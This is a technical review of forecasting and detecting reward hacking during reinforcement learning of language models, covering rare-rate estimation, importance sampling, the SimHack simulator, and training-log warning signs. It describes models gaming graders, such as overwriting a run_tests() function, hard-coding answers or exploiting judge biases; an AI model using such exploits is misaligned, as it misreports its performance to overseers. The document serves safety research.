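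The results come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14 patterns that were already public. Newer judges may accept few of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the others. They did not train against it because, even with planted answers, the highest exposure would have been below 0.17. Another recent judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, and the model being trained exploited this when "{" was common enough at the start of training.

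## Estimating exploit rates too low to observe

Even if a forecaster samples the starting model and finds no exploit, the model's exploit rate may be high enough to matter. If the rate is p, the chance that n samples contain no exploit is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n samples without an exploit, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

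Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each starting model and prompt set, so the upper limit on the rate of a pattern they never saw is 0.075%. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts would contain about 58 exploits. To show that the run would average at most one exploit, a forecaster would need about 230,000 samples without an exploit, three times the number of rollouts in the run. To show that the chance of even one exploit is below 5%, they would need about 4.5 million such samples.

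Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were enough to suggest that the unseen pattern would not take over during their runs. Even if a judge always accepted the pattern, its exposure would be at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any exploit took over in their main runs. The same result is weaker evidence about a longer run. At an exposure of 0.19, their timing formula predicts onset near step 1,550, which is well after their runs ended but before the end of a 2,000-step run.

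A forecaster also has to replace the zero with some number. Lyu and colleagues add half a sighting to the count, a standard correction that turns zero in 4,000 into a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Deng and colleagues use logarithms of the starting rates, which are undefined at zero, so they replace zeros with a small positive number. Both are conventions that make the arithmetic possible and contain no information about how rare the exploit is.

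### Calculating the rate of a fixed string

If the exploit is a known string, one pass through the model is enough to calculate its rate, without waiting for the model to write it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the chance that it writes the whole string is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens. For example, a string of five tokens with a probability of 5% each has a rate of about 1 in 3.2 million.

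Lyu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.976 in their core runs when they estimated rates by multiplying token probabilities, compared with 0.974 when they sampled. The product needs to cover the whole string. The AUROC fell to 0.543 when they used the average log-probability per token, because that average favours short, repetitive strings and does not measure how often the model writes them.

The planted strings were common enough to count, so this test does not show how well the method works for rare ones. The method also requires the exact wording of the string, but a program that cheats a test suite can take countless forms, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of words before the program.

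### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can handle exploits with many forms. The forecaster draws samples from a second model, called the proposal, that exploits more often than the subject model (the one whose rate they want to know). They then give each sample a weight to correct for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the subject writes output y, let q(y) be the probability that the proposal writes it, and let E(y) be 1 if y is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Then:

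estimated rate = average of E(y) × p(y)/q(y) over samples from the proposal

The proposal writes y with frequency q(y), and multiplying by p(y)/q(y) turns this back into p(y).

Suppose that the subject begins its reasoning with a plan to edit the test file once in 100,000 attempts, and that half of these attempts end in an exploit, so the true rate is 1 in 200,000. If the proposal begins with this plan 20% of the time, each sample containing the plan gets a weight of 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005. Of 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 200 contain the plan and about 100 end in an exploit, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00005/1,000, which is 1 in 200,000. If the 1,000 samples had come from the subject instead, they would almost certainly have contained no exploit.

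Suppose the subject also has a likelier route to the exploit. Once in 10,000 attempts, it reasons normally and then writes careless code that happens to fool the grader. The proposal, which nearly always plans to cheat or writes something harmless, takes this route once in a million attempts. A batch of 1,000 samples will miss this route 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will still be about 1 in 200,000, which is now 21 times too low. In the rare batch that does include it, that one sample has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, which is nearly 1,000 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is correct, but someone with a single batch will almost always get a number that is far too low.

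The ideal proposal would write only exploits, in the same proportions as the subject does. Every sample would then have the same weight, equal to the true exploit rate, so one sample would be enough. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing how the subject exploits, so practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### Opening lines from a donor model

EleutherAI built its proposal from a copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the model being studied. It gave the model programming problems whose graders each had one deliberate flaw, and each prompt included a hint that was enough to exploit the flaw. A second grader without the flaw provided the true score.

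EleutherAI fine-tuned the copy, called the donor, on problems followed by exploits with no reasoning in between. When the donor was then allowed to reason before answering, it still exploited the grader in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally stated the intention to do so. EleutherAI started the subject's reasoning with the first few words of the donor's and let the subject finish. Only those words came from the donor, so the weight is their probability under the subject divided by their probability under the donor.

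The training had not directly targeted the donor's reasoning, and its openings remained fairly probable under the subject. Given five-word openings from the donor, the subject's first checkpoint exploited in 4.1% of attempts. Openings from Qwen 3 8B, a model from another family with the same kind of training, led to exploits in 3.8% of attempts but were far less probable under the subject. Openings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was prompted to write suitable ones, led to exploits in only 0.5% of attempts.

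Even so, the early estimates were much too low.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 | 60 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 | 90,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 91 | 35 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 | 5.5 |

The error factors here are calculated from the estimated and real rates. EleutherAI's table gives errors ten times larger at checkpoints 6 and 25, apparently by mistake, and its text describes the early estimates as 2 to 5 orders of magnitude too low. The early estimates were also erratic because each depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the real rate rose by half. From checkpoint 76 on, the estimates were about 2 to 4 times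 too high and exceeded 100%, which is possible because each estimate is an average of weights.

The early errors resemble the one in the worked example. The donor's openings contained an explicit plan to cheat, while most of the subject's early exploits looked accidental, so the proposal missed the most likely route to the exploit.

The estimates were closer for four more complicated types of exploit, which direct sampling did not find until checkpoint 25, when the estimate was 0.081% and the sampled rate was 0.099%. At checkpoint 6, when direct sampling had found none of these exploits, importance sampling estimated their rate at 0.0074%. The method is meant for this situation, but direct sampling made too few attempts to check the estimate. It made 64 attempts on each of 62 problems, or 3,968 in all, and by the rule of three, finding no exploits in that many attempts only excludes rates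 above about 0.075%.

### Whether the trend predicts which exploits emerge

EleutherAI then tested whether rising estimates could predict which types of exploit would appear in more than 10% of outputs before training ended. For each type, it fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope as the predictive score.

| Method | AUROC from two checkpoints | AUROC from three checkpoints |
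|---|---|---|
| Openings from the donor copy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last method resembles the string calculation that worked for Lyu and colleagues. It failed here, probably because a few example programs represent the possible exploits poorly and because the model normally reasons before it writes a program.

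EleutherAI calls the perfect score inconclusive. There were only 6 positive and 10 negative cases, and 8 of the negatives came from a model trained on ordinary data instead of exploits. AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one, so 48 of the 60 comparisons were between a model trained on exploits and one that was not. A score that only separated these two kinds of model, and ranked the other 12 pairs at random, would have an expected AUROC of 0.90, the same as the donor method achieved from two checkpoints.

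The step from 0.90 to 1.00 depends on the two negatives from the exploit-trained model. The donor method ranked both below all six positives, and a random ranking would do this one time in 28. The result is encouraging but based on very little data. The comparison between methods is more informative, since the other three methods could not reliably separate the two models.

EleutherAI says that the exploit types used for training and testing did not overlap, but it also says that training used the 611 problems of the test split, and its step counts are consistent with that number. If the subject did train on the exploit types it was tested on, the prediction was even easier.

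All of this training was supervised fine-tuning. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but they learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. Fine-tuning was cheaper and gave smoother learning curves, which make trends easier to extrapolate. Each step of fine-tuning on exploits raises their probability, but in reinforcement learning a slope measured before the first rewarded exploit could miss the increase entirely.

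### Other methods for rare outputs

Other researchers have worked on the same estimation problem, mostly to find out how often a deployed model will misbehave. They tested their methods on fixed models and did not use the estimates to forecast a training run. Among the methods in this section, only the string calculation has been compared with reinforcement learning outcomes, and only for exploits common enough to count directly.

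Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built a proposal without fine-tuning. They weakened the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and let the original model take over after the first few tokens, much as EleutherAI's subject does. Weakening the signal too much produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's, so they searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, they compared it with direct sampling only on requests where 10,000 direct samples had found at least one harmful answer. They also tested only single replies from models that do not reason first, so their results do not cover the setting where EleutherAI's estimates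 failed.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal distribution. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the promising groups and drops some in the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, an answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. The estimated rate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour.

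In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions of 14,336 samples. But the standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000, so a single repetition could be far off, and this version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When Liu and colleagues grouped the answers at random, 91% of the repetitions found no toxic story. To use this method, a forecaster would therefore need some sign of progress towards an exploit, such as whether the model has opened the grader's files.

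Weighted ensemble sampling has an advantage when the list of exploits is incomplete. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the same samples. For the widest definition, the errors of weighted ensemble sampling ranged from 1% to 14%, while estimates from two methods with proposals built for the original definition were about 60% too low. A donor trained on known exploits could similarly miss new ones, even if someone later extended the grader's list.

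Testing any of these methods at very low rates requires a model small enough to sample billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran models with one to four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens that the models predicted on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling generally did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating its tail. But if importance sampling finds no input that triggers the output, its estimate is zero.

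Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid most of these zeros by breaking the event into easier stages. For example, five stages with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. They search over internal activations instead of inputs. Their method often scored best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could score better. A developer deciding whether to launch a run may prefer overestimates, since an underestimate can hide an exploit.

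The rate also varies between prompts, and a few may account for most of the risk. Angell and colleagues reworded each harmful request 25 times, and for one request Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate ranged from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. For misuse, 86% of its forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the real value. The same method might estimate the exploit rate on the worst prompt in a training set. It would not show whether the exploit becomes dominant, because an exploit confined to a few prompts gives GRPO few groups with a successful exploit to learn from.

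## Simulating a planned run from smaller ones

Even knowing a model's exact rate of exploiting at the start would not be enough to predict when an exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues found that models that exploited more at the start sometimes reached onset later than models that exploited less, and that the same starting model reached onset at different steps under different training recipes. They therefore built SimHack, a simulator that learns from small runs how exploiting spreads through a set of prompts and uses this to forecast larger planned runs.

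### What the starting rate leaves out

The clearest evidence comes from changing the order of the prompts. Some orders delayed onset far more than others, even though the starting model, the prompts and therefore the starting rate were the same.

The learning rate can matter just as much. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each. In one condition, the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem and made up about 13% of rewarded answers before reinforcement learning. After training at a learning rate of 0.001, its share averaged 16% across ten seeds, ranging from 2% to 56%. At 0.003, its share rose in every seed, by an average of 60 percentage points.

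Li and colleagues also show how one prompt affects another. All the problems share the model's parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, such answers fell to 2.5% of rewarded answers at the lower learning rate. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems on which the grader accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered. A starting rate averaged over prompts does not capture these effects.

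The choice of problems matters too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on two sets of 992 coding problems, with ten seeds each. On the harder set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, exploits eventually outnumbered correct programs in every run. On the easier set, where it initially solved 49%, this happened in 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later on average. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit. But the model may also have exploited less on them from the start, so the experiment isolates the recipe less cleanly than reordering does.

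*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. Two runs can start with the same acceptance rate and the same share of exploits among accepted answers, and exploiting can still emerge early, late or never, because its emergence also depends on whether the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones happen to favour exploits even more.

### How the simulator works

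SimHack ignores the text of the programs. For each prompt it stores three probabilities: that the model writes a correct program, an exploit, or anything else. A simulated run goes as follows:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step. For each one, draw as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, using the prompt's three probabilities.
2. Calculate each outcome's advantage within its group, as GRPO would.
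3. Use the correct programs and exploits that came up to update the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in this step.
4. Repeat until the run ends, and record the first step at which at least half of the outcomes are exploits.

Repeating the whole run with new random draws gives a distribution of onsets.

The update in the third step works on log-odds relative to "anything else". For each prompt, SimHack keeps the starting log-odds fixed and tracks an offset, which is how far training has moved them. Leaving out a smoothing term and the scaling for the learning rate, the rule is:

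new offset = (1 + A) × old offset + b

The multiplicative term A enlarges or shrinks an existing offset. It has no effect while the offset is zero, so the additive term b has to create the initial offset. Both terms depend on the samples drawn at each step, and they vary across prompts and behaviours.

With 992 prompts and two behaviours that can affect others, there are 1,984 prompt-behaviour combinations. A table of every combination's effect on every other would need 3.9 million numbers for A and as many for b. SimHack instead gives each combination two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how it responds to them, and multiplies the lists together to get each effect. This leaves few enough parameters to estimate from a handful of runs.

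This example follows one step with two prompts and uses invented effects. On prompt 1, which is hard, the model started with exploits in 5% of attempts and correct programs in another 5%. On prompt 2, it started with 1% exploits and 50% correct programs. Earlier steps have already raised both exploit offsets to 0.5. The current step trains only on prompt 1 and draws one exploit and seven failures, so the exploit has an advantage of about 2.65. Each unit of advantage adds 0.02 to A for both prompts, 0.10 to b for prompt 1 and 0.05 to b for prompt 2.

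| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate before the step | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Old offset | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 + A | 1.053 | 1.053 |
| b | 0.265 | 0.132 |
| New offset | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Exploit rate after the step | 10.4% | 1.9% |

Exploiting became more common on prompt 2 even though the step never sampled that prompt. The result also depended on luck. From the same starting point, there was a one-in-three chance that all eight attempts on prompt 1 would fail. Every advantage would then be zero, and the rate of exploiting would not change on either prompt.

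To estimate the effects, Deng and colleagues fit SimHack to records of real runs, called reference runs. They give it the rollouts from each step and adjust its parameters so that its predicted behaviour matches the run's. For a new recipe, they keep those parameters and enter the new model's starting probabilities, the new prompt order, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The simulator then relies only on its own random draws, so small errors can accumulate over a run.

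An earlier paper, *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), simulated how a model's loss on one example would change under different sequences of training examples. SimHack simulates behaviour instead of loss, and includes the randomness of sampling.

### The runs and the two loopholes

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. Twenty of these used the environment in which a program can pass by handling only the examples in the prompt. The other 305 had a different loophole, which they call Overwrite. In these runs, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not include the function's code. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader runs the model's version, which may test nothing.

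The definition of an exploit in Overwrite includes failed attempts to cheat and working solutions that come with a harmful test function. A test function counts as harmful if, among other things, it is weaker than the full test suite, which typically has dozens of cases. A model that solves the problem and adds three easy tests of its own may therefore count as exploiting. Even at onset, some rollouts counted as exploits may contain correct code.

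### The test on eight recipes

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten Overwrite runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast eight recipes for the 4B model by simulating 100 runs of each. For comparison, they trained ten real runs of each recipe, used five to forecast the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

The table gives the error in the forecast median onset and the pinball loss for the forecast of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. This loss penalizes late forecasts more heavily than early ones.

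| Recipe for the 4B model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Pinball loss, SimHack | Pinball loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Exploit-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Exploit-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
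| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. But with only eight recipes, SimHack's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

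The zeros in the first row probably mean that the typical run with the lower learning rate never reached onset. The last step of such a run is recorded as its onset, so any forecast of "not before the end" has zero error. Excluding the lower-learning-rate recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack did much less well on early onsets, which matter most to someone deciding when to stop a run. Its small lead in pinball loss over the five real runs comes entirely from the recipe that puts exploit-prone prompts last. Without that recipe, the real runs have a lower average loss, 0.055 against SimHack's 0.069.

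### Why five real runs did worse

Onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a poor guide to the median of the next five. This is why simulations based on a smaller model could predict onset better than real runs of the recipe itself.

Suppose ten runs reach onset at steps 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 150, so their median is 105. A random split might put the runs at 60, 70, 80, 100 and 130 in one half, which gives that half a median of 80 and the other a median of 120. Using 80 to forecast 120 gives an error of 33%, and using 120 to forecast 80 gives an error of 50%. A forecast of 105 would be off by 13% for the median of 120 and 31% for the median of 80. These errors are about half as large on average because 105 lies between the two medians.

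The same reasoning implies a limit on how well any forecast could do in the real test. A forecaster who knew the median of all ten runs in advance should have had about half the error of the five-run forecast, or roughly 12%. SimHack's error was 11.3%. Most of that could be noise in the five runs used for scoring, so a better simulator might not have scored noticeably better. Researchers would need many more seeds per recipe to find out how accurate SimHack is.

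Comparing recipes with real runs also takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard calculation for final scores: if the difference between two recipes is as large as the standard deviation between seeds, detecting it reliably takes 16 seeds of each recipe. If the difference is 40% as large, it takes about 99 of each. The same arithmetic applies to average onsets.

The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total. A single run of the 4B model takes about 49, so five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. However, SimHack also needs the starting probabilities for every prompt, and Deng and colleagues don't report how much compute it took to measure them. They drew 1,024 programs for each of the 992 prompts, or about a million, which is about 20 times as many as a 200-step run generates at 256 per step. This sampling is needed only once per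 starting model, but it could take more compute than the reference runs.

The published results also don't include a simpler forecast for comparison, such as predicting the median onset of the small reference runs for every recipe. Because the scores are noisy, a crude rule like this might have done fairly well on some recipes.

### Choosing an order for the prompts

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose between prompt orders. They designed several orders by hand to delay exploiting, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and used them in real training runs. They compared these with four standard orders: random, easy prompts first, exploit-prone prompts first, and exploit-prone prompts last. On average, onset came 96.6% later with the chosen orders. Before onset, the rate of correct programs without exploits was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

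This is a large effect for a change that requires no extra training compute. It is less clear how much of the effect is due to the simulator, because Deng and colleagues do not report real runs for the hand-made orders that SimHack rated poorly. Those orders might also have delayed onset.

Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. But if the four chosen orders all had later onsets than the four standard ones in both simulation and reality, ranking the orders randomly within each group would already give 0.76 on average. The result therefore supports SimHack's ability to tell a good group of orders from an ordinary one, but is little evidence that it can rank orders within a group.

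The runs also showed that more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Larger groups had the opposite effect in the key-and-hammer experiments, but those held the total number of attempts fixed. Here each step always used 16 prompts, so larger groups meant more programs per step. Onset may therefore take fewer steps without taking less compute.

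Easy-first ordering reached onset sooner than many alternatives, while Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce exploiting. They replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas an easy-first order only moves the hard problems later in the run. Both results make sense if correct programs compete with exploits for reinforcement. This competition could also explain why Lyu and colleagues saw no takeover on easy prompts, even at high exposure.

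SimHack's additive terms can also show which prompts are most likely to spread exploiting to other prompts. In the environment with visible examples, the top-ranked prompt asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Ordinary wrong programs were more common at the start, but hard-coded answers like these eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues suggest inspecting high-ranked prompts before training, but do not report whether removing them delays the onset of exploiting.

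### What SimHack needs in advance

SimHack can only forecast an exploit that has appeared in the reference runs and that an automatic check can recognize. If the 0.6B model never finds an exploit that the 4B model will find, the reference runs contain no information about how that exploit spreads. If the check misses an exploit because the program passes every test, SimHack counts the program as correct and forecasts healthy progress.

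The planned run also has to use prompts from the reference runs, because SimHack learns separate numbers for each prompt. This may be fixable, since Deng and colleagues note that a successor to *Simfluence* can handle new examples. They also fitted SimHack separately for each loophole, and all eight recipes in the main test used Overwrite. The results don't show that what it learns about one exploit carries over to another.

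The starting probabilities are another weakness, even with a million samples. If none of the 1,024 programs sampled for a prompt contains an exploit, the true rate could still be up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. SimHack replaces the estimate of zero with a small number, and the forecast may depend on that number.

Changing the recipe may also change how prompts affect each other, while SimHack assumes these effects carry over from the small model to the large one. For a new learning rate, it only rescales the size of each update, which worked for the one lower rate tested. But in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a high enough learning rate made the model favour wrong answers that it had learned to avoid at lower rates. Rescaling alone might miss such a reversal.

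These requirements suit a developer who has already seen an exploit in small runs, cannot fully repair the grader, and wants to choose among recipes for a larger run on the same prompts. Deng and colleagues recommend SimHack for predicting when an exploit will emerge and comparing the risk of different recipes, but say it does not reproduce every detail of a real run.

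## Warning signs in rewards and training logs

Simulation and exposure forecasts both need a list of possible exploits. A run's logs might reveal an exploit that nobody listed, because an exploit that earns reward changes the reward itself and often the length or wording of the outputs. Developers already record most of these signals at every step. A signal can serve as a forecast only if it changes well before onset. One that changes at onset only confirms that an exploit is taking over, and one that changes later only helps to diagnose a run that has already gone wrong.

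### Jumps in reward

Mean reward usually rises too late to warn of an exploit. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the grader always accepts the exploit, and 5% of the 256 rollouts in a step use it. Mean reward rises from 0.30 to about 0.335. Sampling noise alone moves the mean by about 0.03 from step to step, so nobody would notice. When half of the rollouts use the exploit, mean reward is 0.65 and the jump is obvious, but by most definitions onset has already happened.

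The jump also looks like success. In the five-seed experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% on average, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Measuring how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward can help interpret a jump in reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang et al.) reports that a shortcut score based on this measure rose sharply as a model began to exploit a loophole, but fell in a GRPO run without hacking. The score helps to separate hacking from real progress, but it gives no advance warning because it rose at the same time as the reward.

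### Why reward variance peaks at takeoff

Prime Intellect tracked the variance of its hidden reward within groups of rollouts while a model learned to write "silver". At first the word was rare and the variance was close to zero. Over roughly 20 steps, the word spread to about half of the outputs and the variance climbed steeply. The variance fell back towards zero after the word passed half of outputs for good, a point Prime Intellect calls liftoff. In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when the word was already in 34% to 58% of outputs.

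This follows from the arithmetic of a yes-or-no reward. If a share x of the outputs contains the word, the standard deviation of the hidden reward is √(x(1 − x)), as in the formula for the advantage. The variance is the square of this:

variance = x(1 − x)

| Share of outputs with the word | Variance of the hidden reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 34% | 0.224 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 58% | 0.244 |
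| 90% | 0.090 |

The variance is highest at one half, where Prime Intellect also places liftoff, so the variance peak and liftoff must coincide if the word is about equally common on every prompt. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so sampling noise can easily shift the observed maximum by a step or two.

The climb before the peak comes earlier, but it contains no information beyond the share of outputs with the word. A developer who can calculate the hidden reward's variance already knows what the exploit is and could count it directly. If the exploit is unknown, the developer can calculate only the variance of the total reward. If the grader accepts 30% of answers at the start, that variance rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and then falls as acceptance approaches 100%, whether the model is learning the exploit or learning to solve the problems honestly.

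Prime Intellect suggests two signals that can be tracked without knowing the exploit: a sudden drop in the visible score, and changes in the frequency of words unrelated to the task. For example, "iron" became more common when Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday". It doesn't report a lead time for either signal.

### Divergence from the true score

A gap between reward and true score is much better evidence, because luck on honest attempts affects both scores equally. If every exploit gets a reward of 1 and a true score of 0, and the two scores agree on all other answers, the average gap equals the share of rollouts with an exploit. If that share is 5%, a step with 256 rollouts would contain about 13 where the scores disagree, even though mean reward had hardly moved.

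Khalifa and colleagues used this gap to track cheating on their arithmetic puzzles. The models that learned to cheat did so within 100 steps, so a developer who checked the true score only every 50 steps might have had one chance to catch the change. The amount of warning depends on how fast the exploit grows and how often the developer can calculate the true score.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) tracks the ratio of progress on held-out problems to progress in training reward, which should stay near one in a healthy run. For two models trained with groups of four rollouts, the ratio stayed below one throughout training, and the paper treats this as a signature of hacking. But a ratio that is low from the beginning doesn't show when hacking began, and ordinary overfitting to the training problems would lower it too. An exploit that also raised scores on held-out problems could leave the ratio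 near one.

### Drift and length

Developers usually measure how far a model has drifted from its starting model with the KL divergence. To calculate it, they divide the trained model's probability of writing an output by the starting model's, take the logarithm, and average over the trained model's outputs. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier work on learned reward models, in which the true score first rose and then fell as KL increased. The peak depended on the size of the reward model, the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of preference data, so no single KL value predicts when the true score will start to fall in every run. Developers also can't use a KL limit to tell whether a model earned its reward or hacked it.

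KL may barely change as an exploit spreads, even while a warning would still be useful. If training raises an exploit from 1% to 5% of outputs and changes nothing else, KL rises by only 0.04. At 50%, KL reaches 1.6, which is only 0.003 per token in a 500-token output. Ordinary learning could easily hide a change this small.

Drift is easier to see when the outputs collapse. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which reward rose and then collapsed, while KL climbed and the answers shrank towards the minimum length. This fits an exploit based on cutting answers short. With a higher minimum length, reward was more stable and KL stayed near zero.

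Exploits can make outputs longer or shorter. A judge that scores long answers higher encourages padding, whereas an exploit like answering only "{" shortens outputs. If that short answer appears in 5% of rollouts, average length falls by about 5%, which normal training could also cause. Some exploits hardly change the surface features of an answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compared hacking and non-hacking answers at steps 5 and 10 and found average surface measurements within about 10% of each other. In one setting, the hacking answers had higher averages at step 5 and lower ones at step 10. The paper relies on signals from inside the model instead.

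*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out another weakness of watching a fixed list of features. If developers use a metric to penalize the model or to decide when to stop training, that metric also comes under optimization pressure. For example, if they penalize long answers, length may look normal while the model finds another way to get high scores from the judge.

### Dating onset from finished logs

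Reading the outputs gives an investigator more evidence than a few averages do. Wang and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could investigate this way in CHERRL, their environment with biases planted in a judge. For each step, the agent saw the prompts, the outputs, their scores and the grading criteria, but not which features earned a bonus or what the scores would have been without the bonus.

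The agent typically compared outputs from early and late in the run, formed a hypothesis about a shortcut, and wrote code to count how often the shortcut appeared at steps in between. It then narrowed the search to the period when the count rose. Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers for three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. All three methods in this table used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus.

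| Planted feature | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Favoured word, instructions | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Favoured phrase, health | 91 | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| Polite closing, health | 68 | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | 474 | No alert |

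The agent's errors add up to 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code. Most of the 120 come from the format run, where the reference date is uncertain. Claude Code did worse with Anthropic's own models, and its errors totaled 269 to 420 steps. With one of those models, it dated self-praise on health questions to step 158, about 300 steps too early. Showing the scores to the fixed monitor did not help, and it still missed three runs.

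But the agent had the complete log, and its method requires comparing earlier outputs with outputs from after the change, which would not exist yet during a live run. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and concluded that a shortcut began at step 631, when it had actually begun around step 116.

Developers could rerun the agent on the growing log, since each investigation cost only about five cents. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and their experiment gives no false-alarm rate because hacking took over in all six runs. Testing the agent on their two other runs, in which the planted feature never became common, would have been a useful start.

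### Stress-testing the judge during training

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for outputs whose scores depend more on format than on content. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an output with a different format but the same content, such as paragraphs in place of bullet points. It makes five more by paraphrasing the content or extracting its main points while keeping the format. It then calculates:

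format share = drop from format changes / (drop from format changes + drop from content changes)

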